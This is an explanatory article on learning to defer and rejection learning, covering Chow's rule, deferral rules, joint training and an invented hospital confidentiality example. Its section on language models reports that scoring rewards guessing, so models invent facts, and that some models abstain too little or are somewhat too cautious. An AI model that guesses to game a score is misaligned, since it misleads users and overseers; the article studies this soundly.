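# Learning to defer and rejection learning: training models to hand cases, including moral conflicts, to humans

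## What it means for a model to hand a case to a human

Learning to defer is a machine learning method that trains a model to answer some cases itself and pass the rest to a person. It grew out of rejection learning, which goes back to the 1950s and trains a model to decline cases it would probably get wrong. Both suit work where a program can handle most cases but people are still better at some. In content moderation, an algorithm can remove the obvious violations and leave the rest to human moderators. In radiology, a program can read the X-rays it reads well and send the others to a doctor. The same methods could in principle route moral decisions, such as whether a hospital may break a patient's confidence, although it is much less clear what a correct answer would be.

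### From the case to the final answer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) named learning to defer and laid out its basic two-stage flow in *Predict Responsibly*. The system receives a case, such as a chest X-ray, and either makes a prediction or outputs PASS. If it predicts, that prediction is the result, and if it passes, an outside decision-maker looks at the case and decides.

Later work splits the automated stage into a classifier and a rejector. The classifier produces an answer, for example "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and the rejector selects whether the classifier or a human answers the case. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), the rejector acts first. The party it selects then gives the final answer, and any mistake counts against that party. No one compares the two answers afterward or overrules one of them.

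The rejector has to choose before the human has looked at the case, so it has only a radiologist's record on similar X-rays to predict whether she will read this one correctly. She may also have information that the system lacks. A doctor can order more tests or talk to the patient, for example, and Madras and colleagues include this extra information in their set-up, along with the possibility that the decision-maker is biased or inconsistent. Training changes the classifier and the rejector but not the human. The literature calls her "the expert", a term for any human or model that can be given a case, whether skilled or not.

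### How this differs from advice

In a more familiar arrangement, a human sees the model's output and then decides every case. Mozannar and Sontag describe this as the reverse of their own setting, because the human accepts or rejects the classifier's answer and there is no trained rejector. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues illustrate the contrast with skin cancer in their 2026 survey, *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*. Under what they call human oversight, a dermatologist sees the machine's verdict on a lesion and agrees or disagrees. Under "learning to abstain", their name for rejection and deferral together, an algorithm assigns each lesion to either the machine or the dermatologist, and the two work independently.

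The difference matters because advice changes how people work. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept a recommendation or solve the problem alone, which takes effort. In this model, a rational person may follow recommendations that are less accurate than her own answers would be. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point and the effort of solving the problem subtracts 0.05. If she has a 0.80 chance of being right alone, she expects 0.75 from doing the work, so she does better by accepting a recommendation that has a 0.78 chance of being right.

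People also follow models that are wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which a model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76. Participants who saw its suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. A combined system most needs an independent human answer on low-confidence items. In *Who Should Predict?* (2023), Mozannar, Lang and colleagues cite such over-reliance as a reason to prefer deferral, in which either the classifier or the human predicts.

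Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), however, object in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* that deferral leaves people entirely unassisted on the cases the machine passes on. In their alternative, the machine provides written guidance that doesn't include a decision, and the human decides every case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed design, in which the system chooses both who handles a case and what additional information that party receives, such as retrieved documents. Ordinary learning to defer chooses only the party and takes each party's information as given.

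### The basic vocabulary

The symbol $x$ stands for a case as the system records it. The target label $y$ is the answer that counts as correct in training and testing, and $m$ is the human's answer. $y$ and $m$ can differ even when people also supply the target label. In the X-ray example of Mozannar and colleagues, $y$ could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, while $m$ is the reading of one radiologist who took no part in that consensus. Training requires both $y$ and $m$ for each past case, which makes the data expensive to collect.

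The classifier $h$ turns $x$ into an answer. The rejector $r$ outputs 0 to leave the case with the classifier and 1 to hand it over. A loss is a number that measures how bad an outcome was, and the simplest one, the 0-1 loss, charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For the whole system, the average 0-1 loss that Mozannar and Sontag use comes to

$$L_{0-1}(h,r)=\mathbb{P}\big(r(x)=0\text{ and }h(x)\neq y\big)+\mathbb{P}\big(r(x)=1\text{ and }m\neq y\big).$$

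The first term is the share of all cases that the classifier keeps and gets wrong, and the second is the share that the human receives and gets wrong. Each case can add to only one term. If the rejector hands over an X-ray that the classifier would have misread, the classifier's error adds to neither term, because nobody uses its prediction. Rejection learning keeps the first term but replaces the human's error with a fixed penalty.

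System accuracy is 1 minus this loss, that is, the share of all cases that end with a correct answer, whoever gave it. Coverage is the share that the classifier answers itself. Imagine 100 cases, of which the classifier answers 80 and gets 76 right, while a human takes the other 20 and gets 17 right. Coverage is 80% and system accuracy is 93%. The classifier's 95% on its own cases sounds better than either, but a classifier can raise that figure just by keeping fewer and easier cases. (Usage varies: Punzi and colleagues define coverage this way, whereas the "coverage constraint" of Mozannar and colleagues caps the share that goes to the human.)

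Many of the later arguments use the probability of a label given the case, written $\mathbb{P}(y \mid x)$. Among all cases with the same recorded features, the probability of "pneumonia" is the share that have "pneumonia" as their target label. If that share is 0.7, no classifier working from those features can be right on more than 70% of these cases, however much data it trains on. A human can, because she may see differences between the cases that the features don't record. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) makes this point about the best possible classifier. Handing cases to a human can therefore help even when the classifier can't be improved.

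The human also has some probability of being right on a given case, $\mathbb{P}(m=y \mid x)$. Most work simplifies by treating this probability as constant over time. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning.

A system can't observe these probabilities directly, so it has to estimate them. The estimates are calibrated if they match how often the system is right. For example, a calibrated classifier that assigns 0.9 confidence to each of a large batch of cases gets about 90% of them right. Punzi and colleagues warn that ordinary training doesn't account for calibration and often produces false confidence. This is a serious fault in a system that uses its confidence to choose who answers, because it will keep cases it should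 hand over. Calibration alone is not enough, however. If 70% of all target labels are "no pneumonia", a program that always answers "no pneumonia" with confidence 0.7 is calibrated on average, but its confidence is the same for every case and so can't be used to choose which ones to hand over.

The last term is the model class, the set of functions from which training can choose. A linear class, for example, contains only rules that weight each feature, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. Mozannar and colleagues see good reason to use small classes like this one, because data with human answers is expensive. Often no function in a small class is right on every case, so it matters which cases the chosen function gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population of two groups that no single straight line can classify well. A linear classifier trained on everyone does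 badly on both groups. But if a human already handles one group perfectly, the classifier can ignore that group and fit its line to the other. The classifier that performs best alone is therefore not always the best one to pair with a particular human.

### When a moral rule and a learned judgment disagree

Some systems combine explicit rules with a trained model. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues thirteen ways to do this. In one, "Division by Competence", the system applies the rules wherever they can settle the matter, and asks the language model or a person when it meets an unknown or a conflict. The paper's rules are things like regulations, protocols and authority limits, but a designer could write down a moral rule in the same way.

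A moral-rule conflict is a case in which an explicit moral rule and the system's learned judgment recommend different actions. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied this in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, using the rule against cutting in line. They suggest that a customer who just wants a glass of tap water can usually go to the front, while a customer who wants a soda has to wait, even if both would hold up the line equally. Explicit rules go wrong when they are too general for an unusual case, and learned judgment goes wrong when the exception looks nothing like the training examples. A policy of always following one of them therefore accepts all of that one's errors.

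A clash between two explicit rules differs from a moral-rule conflict. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) defines such a clash as a situation in which no available action satisfies both obligations. Ranking the rules can resolve it. In *Formal Raising* (2026), an attacker asks where someone is, and lying is the best action because protecting life ranks above truthfulness; a human may step in when the ranking leaves two actions tied. Ranking rules can't resolve a moral-rule conflict, because only one side of that conflict is a rule.

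Some hybrid designs rule out conflicts between a learned recommendation and an explicit rule. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) use the learned component to establish facts and reserve all moral judgment for explicit principles, because they argue that a record of what people approve of doesn't show what is right. The learned component never recommends an action, so no such conflict can arise.

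### A hospital example

In an invented example, a hospital runs an automated assistant that handles requests for information about patients. A written rule forbids the assistant to disclose a diagnosis without the patient's consent. The assistant also has a classifier trained on the hospital's past rulings. The classifier sometimes favours disclosure because some of those rulings allowed staff to warn a person at risk. The assistant can answer "withhold" or "disclose", or it can hand the request to a privacy officer or an ethicist. *Follow the Norm* (2026) tests language models on similar choices. It includes 50 scenarios in which an AI assistant discovers a secret that its user is keeping from a partner and has to conceal or reveal it.

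Three requests arrive without the patient's consent, so the rule gives "withhold" for each. In Case A, an employer asks for an employee's diagnosis, and the classifier also outputs "withhold". In Case B, a relative asks about a heritable condition that he may carry. In Case C, disclosure would warn an identified person of a threat to them. The classifier outputs "disclose" in B and C, so both are moral-rule conflicts. The table gives each party's chance of being right, again with invented numbers.

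| Case | Model (the classifier) | Privacy officer | Ethicist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: an employer's request | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| B: a relative asking about a heritable condition | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| C: a threat to an identified person | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The 0.70 in Case B means that among requests with the same recorded features, "disclose" matches the target label 70 times in 100. Since there are only two answers, the rule's "withhold" matches it the other 30 times. In Case C the split is 55 to 45, so the rule's "withhold" is almost as likely to be right as the model's "disclose". If the rejector sends Case C to the ethicist, she doesn't see the classifier's answer, and the hospital follows hers.

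Conflict with the rule and uncertainty can occur separately. A classifier could contradict the rule with a 0.97 chance of being right, or agree with it with only a 0.55 chance. A rejector trained on the 0-1 loss responds to the chances of error, so a conflict with the rule affects it only to the extent that conflicts and errors tend to occur in the same cases.

All these numbers depend on the assumption that each request has a right answer, which the target label records. That assumption is open to dispute when a request involves a heritable condition or a threatened stranger, and a later section examines it.

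## Rejecting a case at a fixed cost

Rejection learning needs less data than learning to defer because it doesn't model the human. Each past case needs a target label, but no record of how a human answered. A single number, the rejection cost $c$, represents all the consequences of handing a case to a person, such as staff time, delay and the chance that the person also gets it wrong.

### Chow's rule

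Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, trace rejection learning back to two papers by Chow, from 1957 and 1970. Chow's rule comes from comparing two expected costs. Suppose a right answer costs 0, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs $c$. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of the most likely answer:

$$p(x)=\max_y \mathbb{P}(y\mid x).$$

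A classifier that gives this answer is wrong with probability $1-p(x)$, so its expected cost is $1-p(x)$. Any other answer is at least as likely to be wrong. Rejecting costs $c$ whatever the right answer is. The classifier should therefore answer when $1-p(x)\le c$, which is the same as

$$p(x)\ge 1-c,$$

and reject otherwise. Taking the cheaper option on every case also gives the lowest average cost, so this is the Bayes-optimal rule, the one with the lowest expected loss if all the probabilities were known.

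In the hospital example, let $c=0.2$, so that five rejections cost as much as one error. The classifier then answers only when its top probability is at least 0.8. It answers Case A (0.97) and rejects Case B (0.70) and Case C (0.55). The expected cost over the three cases is 0.03 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.43, compared with 0.03 + 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.78 if it answered all three.

The rejection cost has a natural upper limit. With two possible answers, the top probability is never below 0.5, so a classifier with a rejection cost of 0.5 or more answers every case. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) gives the limit for $m$ possible answers as $(m-1)/m$, the error rate of a random guess.

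All of this assumes that every error is equally bad. A hospital might disagree, since staff can still disclose a diagnosis tomorrow but can't take back one that they disclosed today. Suppose a wrongful disclosure costs 4 and a wrongful refusal costs 1. The same comparison now gives each answer its own threshold. Disclosing has an expected cost of 4 times the chance that "withhold" is right, and this is no more than 0.2 only if "disclose" has a probability of at least 0.95. Withholding still needs 0.8. (In Case C the hospital might want to reverse the costs, because a late warning may be no use to the person under threat.)

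The rule also depends on calibration. If a classifier gave its answers to requests like Case B a probability of 0.85, it would answer them and get 30% wrong, although a rejection cost of 0.2 is meant to make it reject any group of requests with an error rate above 20%.

### Limiting coverage instead

It's often easier to say how many cases people have time for than to set a cost for each rejection. Selective classification uses that number. Mozannar and Sontag describe it as a related framework that limits the probability of rejection instead of assigning a cost to each one. If the hospital's staff can take 20 requests in every 100, coverage has to be at least 80%, and the system rejects the 20 requests on which its confidence is lowest.

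Lower coverage normally means fewer errors among the cases that the classifier keeps. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on answered cases against coverage, so that a designer can see what each extra rejection buys. If the three hospital requests are equally common, the curve has three points:

| Cases answered | Coverage | Error rate on answered cases | Rejection costs that give this result |
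|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 3% | at least 0.03, below 0.30 |
| A and B | 67% | 16.5% | at least 0.30, below 0.45 |
| A, B and C | 100% | 26% | 0.45 or more |

Each rejection cost corresponds to one point on the curve, so the hospital can set either a cost or a coverage and get the same result while the mix of cases stays the same. But if the mix changes, the results differ. In a week with many requests like Case C, a fixed cost would send them all to the staff, who might not be able to keep up. With a fixed coverage of 80%, the classifier would have to answer some of these requests, and it would be right on them little more than half the time.

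Raising the confidence threshold can also lower accuracy on the cases the model still answers. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of cases when its confidence is between 0.8 and 0.9, but on only 85% when its confidence is higher. Moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 rejects the more accurate group, so accuracy on the answered cases falls to 85%. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising the threshold never lowers this accuracy if and only if no band of lower-confidence cases is more accurate, on average, than all the cases above it.

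The condition is close to a restatement of what confidence should mean, as Doku admits. His paper is more useful on when the condition fails. He measured confidence by the number of past observations, which works well when the problem is missing data, such as a new user with few ratings. He then split a set of film ratings by date, so that the system had to predict later tastes from earlier ones. Rejecting cases by observation count now violated the condition as often as rejecting them at random. Signals based on recency, or on disagreement among several models, reduced the violations from three to one or two. A hospital could have the same problem after a change in privacy law, because its classifier would be confident on the basis of thousands of rulings made under the old law.

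### A threshold or a separate rejector

Soen and colleagues divide rejection methods into families by how the system represents rejection. In the score-based family, an engineer trains a classifier and uses its scores to decide when to reject, most simply by setting a threshold on its confidence. This is easy to do, and if $c$ changes, the engineer only has to move the threshold, without retraining the classifier.

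A confidence threshold works poorly if the classifier is confident on cases it often gets wrong. For example, a classifier might use only an urgency score from 0 to 10 and output "disclose" above 5, with confidence that grows with the distance from 5. If many requests with scores above 8 are hoaxes by people who exaggerate an emergency, the classifier does badly on those requests but is at its most confident there. A threshold on its confidence then rejects the requests near 5 first and keeps the hoaxes. A separate rejector could learn to reject everything above 8.

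Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri proposed such a design in 2016. Their method, as Mozannar and Sontag describe it, learns a classifier $h$ and a rejector $r$ as two functions. The loss for the pair is

$$L_c(h,r)=\mathbb{P}\big(r(x)=0\text{ and }h(x)\neq y\big)+c\,\mathbb{P}\big(r(x)=1\big).$$

The first term is the same as in learning to defer, and the second adds $c$ for each rejection. Training both functions together lets the classifier specialize in the cases it will keep.

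Minimising this loss directly is impractical because it counts errors. A small change to $h$ or $r$ usually leaves the count unchanged, which gives a training algorithm no direction for improvement. Engineers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that replaces the count. A surrogate is useful only if minimising it leads to the right decisions, and it is Bayes-consistent if it does so when training can choose from all possible functions. The surrogates of Cortes and colleagues are Bayes-consistent when there are two possible answers.

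The two-function surrogate losses cannot be extended to more than two answers and remain consistent. Mozannar and Sontag credit the proof to *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* (2019). Two answers are a special case because the top probability determines the other, so 0.6 for "disclose" means 0.4 for "withhold". With three answers, a top probability of 0.6 can leave 0.4 and 0 for the others, or 0.2 and 0.2. Chow's rule gives the same decision either way, so a consistent surrogate has to lead to a rejector that is unaffected by the split. The 2019 paper also found that simple baselines could beat the two-function losses in practice, and it went back to confidence thresholds.

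The result ruled out one group of surrogates but not the whole design. Mozannar and Sontag found a consistent loss in 2020 by treating "reject" as one more answer with its own score. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, kept the separate rejector and gave it new surrogates. They proved bounds on how far a trained system falls short on the true loss, given how far it falls short on the surrogate. The bounds cover training the classifier and rejector together, and also training the classifier first with a standard loss and the rejector afterward. The two-stage version is convenient for anyone who already has a large model, which Soen and colleagues note can be prohibitively expensive to retrain. Mao and colleagues report gains over earlier methods on three image datasets.

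### Ambiguous cases and novel cases

A system may reject a case for two different reasons. Schuster's main example is a program that classifies tumours as benign or malignant from two measurements. A new tumour is ambiguous if it falls in a region where the training data contain plenty of both kinds, so more than one answer is likely. Schuster calls a tumour an outlier if its measurements are far from anything in the training data, and other writers call this novelty. Her clearest example of an outlier is a photograph of a cat sent to a program that can classify only dog breeds.

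Chow's rule rejects ambiguous cases. It uses the probabilities of the answers and doesn't measure how familiar a case is. A classifier can be very confident about a strange case, as with the hoaxes above, because nothing in its training lowered its confidence on such cases. A novelty check compares the features of a new case with those of past cases. It doesn't need labels for the past cases, and it can run before the classifier.

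Chow's rule rejects cases B and C because they are ambiguous, but it can miss a moral-rule conflict when the classifier is confident. Such a conflict most resembles ambiguity, because the rule supports one answer and the classifier favors the other. Yet at $c=0.2$, if the classifier gives "disclose" a probability of 0.97, the system discloses even if the rule forbids it.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the written rule is for. If it is a rough guide to what usually turns out to be right, a designer can give the classifier another feature, "the rule forbids this", and the probabilities will reflect the rule's value as evidence. But the rule may instead bind the hospital because the hospital has promised its patients confidentiality. A high probability doesn't cancel a promise, so a designer who takes this view needs a separate instruction to hand over conflicts, however confident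 the classifier is.

Schuster compares rejection with suspending judgment, which in philosophy means neither believing nor disbelieving a claim. Someone may suspend judgment because they lack good enough reason to take either side, a justification that Schuster, following earlier work, calls privative. They may also have a positive reason to suspend, for example that a lottery is fair and nobody could know which ticket will win. She matches ambiguity with the privative kind and novelty with the positive kind, because being unlike the training data is itself a reason to abstain. A conflict with a rule that serves only as evidence gives at most a privative reason, but a conflict with a binding rule gives a positive one and is in that respect closer to novelty, even when the request is ordinary.

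Novelty can also cause a conflict. Suppose an insurer's software requests a patient's genetic results and the hospital has never ruled on anything similar. The classifier will still output an answer, which may contradict the rule only because the request happens to resemble old cases. A novelty check would flag this case, but a confidence threshold might not.

Designers could also put contested cases into the training data with the label "abstain". Schuster objects that labelling takes a lot of time and that people often can't tell which cases a machine will find difficult. The second problem matters less for moral conflicts, since a hospital may want to hand over a request because its own staff find it hard. She also argues that a labelled abstention becomes just another defined answer. It resembles the attitude of someone who thinks a question has no determinate answer, rather than someone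 who thinks it has one but can't yet tell what it is. An ethics committee that labelled Case C this way would need to decide which attitude it meant.

Schuster prefers systems that learn to abstain as part of learning to answer. When a threshold is added to a finished classifier, she says, abstention depends on whether the answer is certain enough, which is a different question from whether the tumour is malignant. She adds that in typical threshold systems the programmer decides when to abstain, so the system hasn't learned to do it. The two designs differ less than she suggests, because her own example of a system that learns to abstain uses a penalty of 0.2 for each abstention, which a person also has to choose. With accurate probabilities, Chow's rule gives the same decisions under both designs.

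### Language models that decline to answer

Recent work on language models, the systems behind chatbots, arrives at the same threshold. A language model can answer a factual question or reply "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep inventing facts partly because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In Chow's terms, this sets $c=1$, which penalizes declining as much as an error, so a guess can never lower the score. Of the ten benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

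They propose writing a confidence target $t$ into each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering. Multiplying by $1-t$ turns this into $p-t$, so answering pays exactly when $p>t$. This is Chow's rule with $t=1-c$.

Other scoring schemes give the same threshold for answering. In their later article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give credit of $t$ for declining and 0 for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one. With $t = 0.8$, which matches the hospital's rejection cost of 0.2, the points are as follows.

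| Scheme | Right answer | Declining | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's costs, as negative points | 0 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Credit for declining | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Smaller reward and penalty | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

The best decision is the same in all four rows, because you can turn any row into any other by adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number.

A model may not respond to the incentive a scoring rule gives it. In the 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 factual questions. All four declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored worse than they would have by declining every question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, a smaller model from Google, tended to decline once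 its confidence fell below about 39% when its instructions gave no threshold. When the instructions did give one, the model gave too little weight to its own confidence and was somewhat too cautious.

Small open models may respond to the wording of a prompt but hardly at all to the threshold it states. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding one line to the prompt, telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain", raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have produced more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

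Moon tested whether these models fail because they can't estimate how likely they are to be right. He showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale from 0 (the threshold has no effect) to 1 (perfect compliance), the models averaged 0.037. So they failed to compare two numbers in the prompt, even when they didn't have to estimate their own accuracy.

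Moon then had an outside program decide whether to answer by comparing the model's corrected confidence with the threshold. It follows the stated cost exactly, so a higher threshold never leads to more answers, but the probabilities it uses can still be wrong. The program did clearly better at a threshold of 0.5 when the correction used data from the same questions. When Moon fitted the correction on one set of questions and applied it to another, the program did worse at 0.75 than the simple "I abstain" line.

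### Who receives the rejected case

So far, each rejected case has had a fixed cost $c$. In practice someone has to handle the case, and as Soen and colleagues point out, the rejection objective doesn't account for how well they do it.

The hospital example shows the harm in ignoring who receives a rejected case. At $c=0.2$ the system rejects Cases B and C. If the privacy officer takes both, her chance of error is 0.35 on B and 0.40 on C, so expected errors over the three cases are 0.03 + 0.35 + 0.40 = 0.78. The model alone would also have made 0.78, so the hospital has paid for her time without reducing expected errors. If the ethicist takes the same two cases, expected errors fall to 0.03 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.38. Chow's rule puts the cost at 0.43 in both situations, because it counts each rejection as 0.2 regardless of who receives the case.

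A better choice of $c$ would help a little. The privacy officer is worse than the model on B and better on C, and with any $c$ from 0.30 up to just below 0.45, the model would send her only C, for a total of 0.73. But with a fixed cost, the model always rejects its least confident cases first. If the only person available were excellent on heritable conditions and poor at judging threats, the hospital would want to hand over B and keep C. No value of $c$ would do this, because the model is less confident about C.

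## Deferring to a particular human

Learning to defer replaces the fixed rejection cost with an estimate, for each case, of how likely a particular human is to be right. This solves the problem of a person who is excellent on heritable conditions but poor at judging threats. Suppose her chance of being right is 0.90 on Case B and 0.50 on Case C. With a fixed cost, the hospital's best option is to send her both cases, which gives 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.63 expected errors over the three cases. A system that models her can send her B and keep C, which lowers the total to 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.58.

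### The deferral rule

To the two kinds of error in the system loss, Mozannar and Sontag allow a designer to add a consultation fee $c(x)$, which can vary from case to case. The loss is then

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{P}\big(r(x)=0\text{ and }h(x)\neq y\big)+\mathbb{P}\big(r(x)=1\text{ and }m\neq y\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,r(x)\big].$$

The last term is the average fee per case.

To find the best rule, compare the two options on a single case. If the classifier answers, it should give the most likely answer, which is wrong with probability $1-p(x)$, as in Chow's rule. If the human answers, she is wrong with probability $1-q(x)$, where $q(x)=\mathbb{P}(m=y\mid x)$, and the system also pays the fee. Handing over is at least as good when $1-q(x)+c(x)\le 1-p(x)$, which is the same as

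$$q(x)-c(x)\ge p(x).$$

Without a fee, the system defers when the human's chance of being right is at least the model's top probability. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this is the Bayes-optimal rule. (In a tie the case goes to the human, but the expected loss is the same either way.)

Suppose the privacy officer is the only person available to the hospital and there is no fee.

| Case | Model | Privacy officer | Who answers | Chance of error |
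|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: an employer's request | 0.97 | 0.96 | Model | 0.03 |
| B: a relative asking about a heritable condition | 0.70 | 0.65 | Model | 0.30 |
| C: a threat to an identified person | 0.55 | 0.60 | Privacy officer | 0.40 |

The total is 0.73 expected errors, compared with 0.78 when the model answers everything. The officer's advantage on Case C is 0.05, so if each consultation carries a penalty above 0.05, it is better not to consult her at all. At a penalty of 0.05, 20 consultations count as much as one error.

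The rule picks the better of two options, which may still be a poor one. Case C goes to someone who is wrong 40% of the time, and if the hospital finds that unacceptable, it has to find someone else to ask. The rule can also leave a case with the model even when the model is very uncertain. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas that lack the usual dark pigment. If the doctor is even worse, the model should make the prediction itself.

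Madras and colleagues also prove that rejection learning is a special case of learning to defer. Suppose the human is wrong with the same probability $e$ on every case and the fee is always $f$. Each case she receives then adds $e+f$ to the loss on average, and the system loss becomes the rejection loss with $c=e+f$. A fixed rejection cost is therefore reasonable for someone who is equally accurate on every case. It doesn't suit the privacy officer, whose chance of error ranges from 0.04 on Case A to 0.40 on Case C.

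Comparing single cases assumes that the rejector's choice on one case does not affect how well the human does on the others. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Too Much of the Same*. They tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up about 3% of the training data. When the methods could hand over only about 10% of all cases, they handed over between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. The human can therefore receive a very different mix of cases from the one she expects. In an experiment where 226 people sorted images of galaxies, those given a very lopsided mix were less accurate on its more common class than those given a balanced mix. An estimate of $q(x)$ from an ordinary mix of cases may thus be too high once the system chooses which cases she sees.

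### Why a person can be worth asking

A human can do better than a classifier because she is more skilled at some kinds of cases or because she has information the classifier lacks. Better training can make up for the difference in skill but not for the missing information.

Suppose first that she sees only the recorded features. Among cases with identical features, she then has no way to tell which ones have which target label, so her answer is independent of the label. Her chance of being right is

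$$q(x)=\sum_k \mathbb{P}(m=k\mid x)\,\mathbb{P}(y=k\mid x)\le \max_k \mathbb{P}(y=k\mid x)=p(x).$$

The sum is a weighted average of the label probabilities, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it, so she can at best match an ideal classifier that always gives the most likely answer. Her skill is useful because real classifiers fall short of this ideal, due to either too little training data or too small a model class.

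If she has extra information, $q(x)$ can exceed $p(x)$. The ethicist in the hospital example must have some, because nobody could improve from 0.55 to 0.80 on Case C using only the recorded features. Perhaps she reads the full letter or calls the person who sent it. If the hospital recorded what she learns, the classifier could use it too, and there would be less reason to defer to her.

The rejector doesn't have this extra information, but it has to predict when the information will help. In an experiment on chest X-rays, Mozannar and Sontag simulated radiologists who were more accurate when the image showed a support device, such as a pacemaker. A patient with a device may have a medical history that the radiologist knows about. The rejector can't see the history, but it can learn that the radiologist does well on images that show a device. Modelling the radiologist improved the system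 when her accuracy differed between images with and without a device. When she was 70% accurate on both, modelling her did no better than a threshold on the classifier's confidence, as the result about a constant chance of error would suggest.

A human who is less accurate overall than the classifier can also be useful, provided she is more accurate on some recognizable group of cases. For example, the privacy officer's average chance of being right over the three requests is 0.737, below the model's 0.740, but together they reach 0.757.

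### Training the classifier and rejector together

The simplest way to apply the deferral rule is to train two models separately. An engineer trains a classifier to be as accurate as possible on all cases, then trains a second model to predict whether the human will be right. The system gives each case to the classifier or the human, whichever it estimates is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag call this the confidence score method. It leads to the optimal rule with unlimited data and no restriction on the model class, but it can fail when the classifier is too simple to fit every case.

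This happens in their example of two groups that no single line can fit. The human handles the larger group perfectly. In one part of that group, the boundary between the answers is a complicated curve that would take a lot of data to learn. In the other part, the recorded features don't separate the answers at all, and the human relies on extra information. Joint training can teach the rejector to send this whole group to the human, so the classifier only has to fit the smaller one.

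Mozannar and Sontag tested this in a simulation with 200 trials. Each trial had two groups of random size, ten features per case, and 1,000 cases each for training and testing. The simulated human used the best possible boundary for one of the groups. The classifier and rejector were both linear. Joint training beat the confidence score method by 6.39 percentage points of system accuracy on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.71 to 9.06. It also did about as well as a system given the group labels during training.

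This gain depended on a training setting called $\alpha$, which controls how much weight the classifier's training gives to cases that the human gets right. The gain was 6.39 points at $\alpha=0$, where those cases get no weight. At $\alpha=0.5$ and $\alpha=1$, joint training only matched the confidence score method, because the classifier was still being trained to fit all the cases. So training the two parts together isn't enough unless the classifier is also trained without the cases that the human can handle.

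A classifier that hasn't learned to handle some cases well because a particular human handles them depends on that human. If the hospital trained a classifier this way around the privacy officer and she then left, the classifier would have to answer the requests she used to handle. Madras and colleagues avoid this by preventing the rejector's training from changing the classifier, which they say keeps the classifier a good predictor on its own. Mozannar and Sontag criticise this choice because it prevents the classifier from adapting to the human.

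Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, worked out how much separate training can cost. They measure the richness of a model class by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Let $d_H$ be this number for the classifier and $d_R$ for the rejector. Let $\Delta$ be the extra error from separate training, for the least favourable population and human but the most favourable classes of those sizes. For problems with two answers, they prove that

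$$\frac{1}{d_H+1}\le\Delta\le\frac{d_R}{d_H}.$$

For linear rules on ten features, the VC dimension is 11 and the lower bound is 1/12, so for some population and some human, separate training does at least 8 percentage points worse. The upper bound shows that the gap can be much smaller when the classifier class is richer. If $d_R$ is 11 and $d_H$ is 1,100, there are classes with those values for which the gap never exceeds one percentage point. A rich classifier has less need to specialize because it can fit everyone, but it may still need to defer because even the best classifier lacks the human's extra information.

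These bounds leave out the difficulty of getting data. Joint training needs the human's answer to every training case, whereas separate training can fit the classifier on past cases the human never saw. A hospital might have thousands of old rulings but only a few hundred cases that the current privacy officer has answered herself. Charusaie and colleagues compared the two approaches on small photographs with a simulated human and found that separate training did better when the human had labelled only a small share of the images.

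Joint training can do better on small datasets when the human has answered every training case. Mozannar and Sontag used the same collection of photographs, with a simulated human who recognised five of the ten kinds of object perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.12% system accuracy, compared with 62.33% for the confidence score method. They attribute the difference to joint training having one network to train instead of two.

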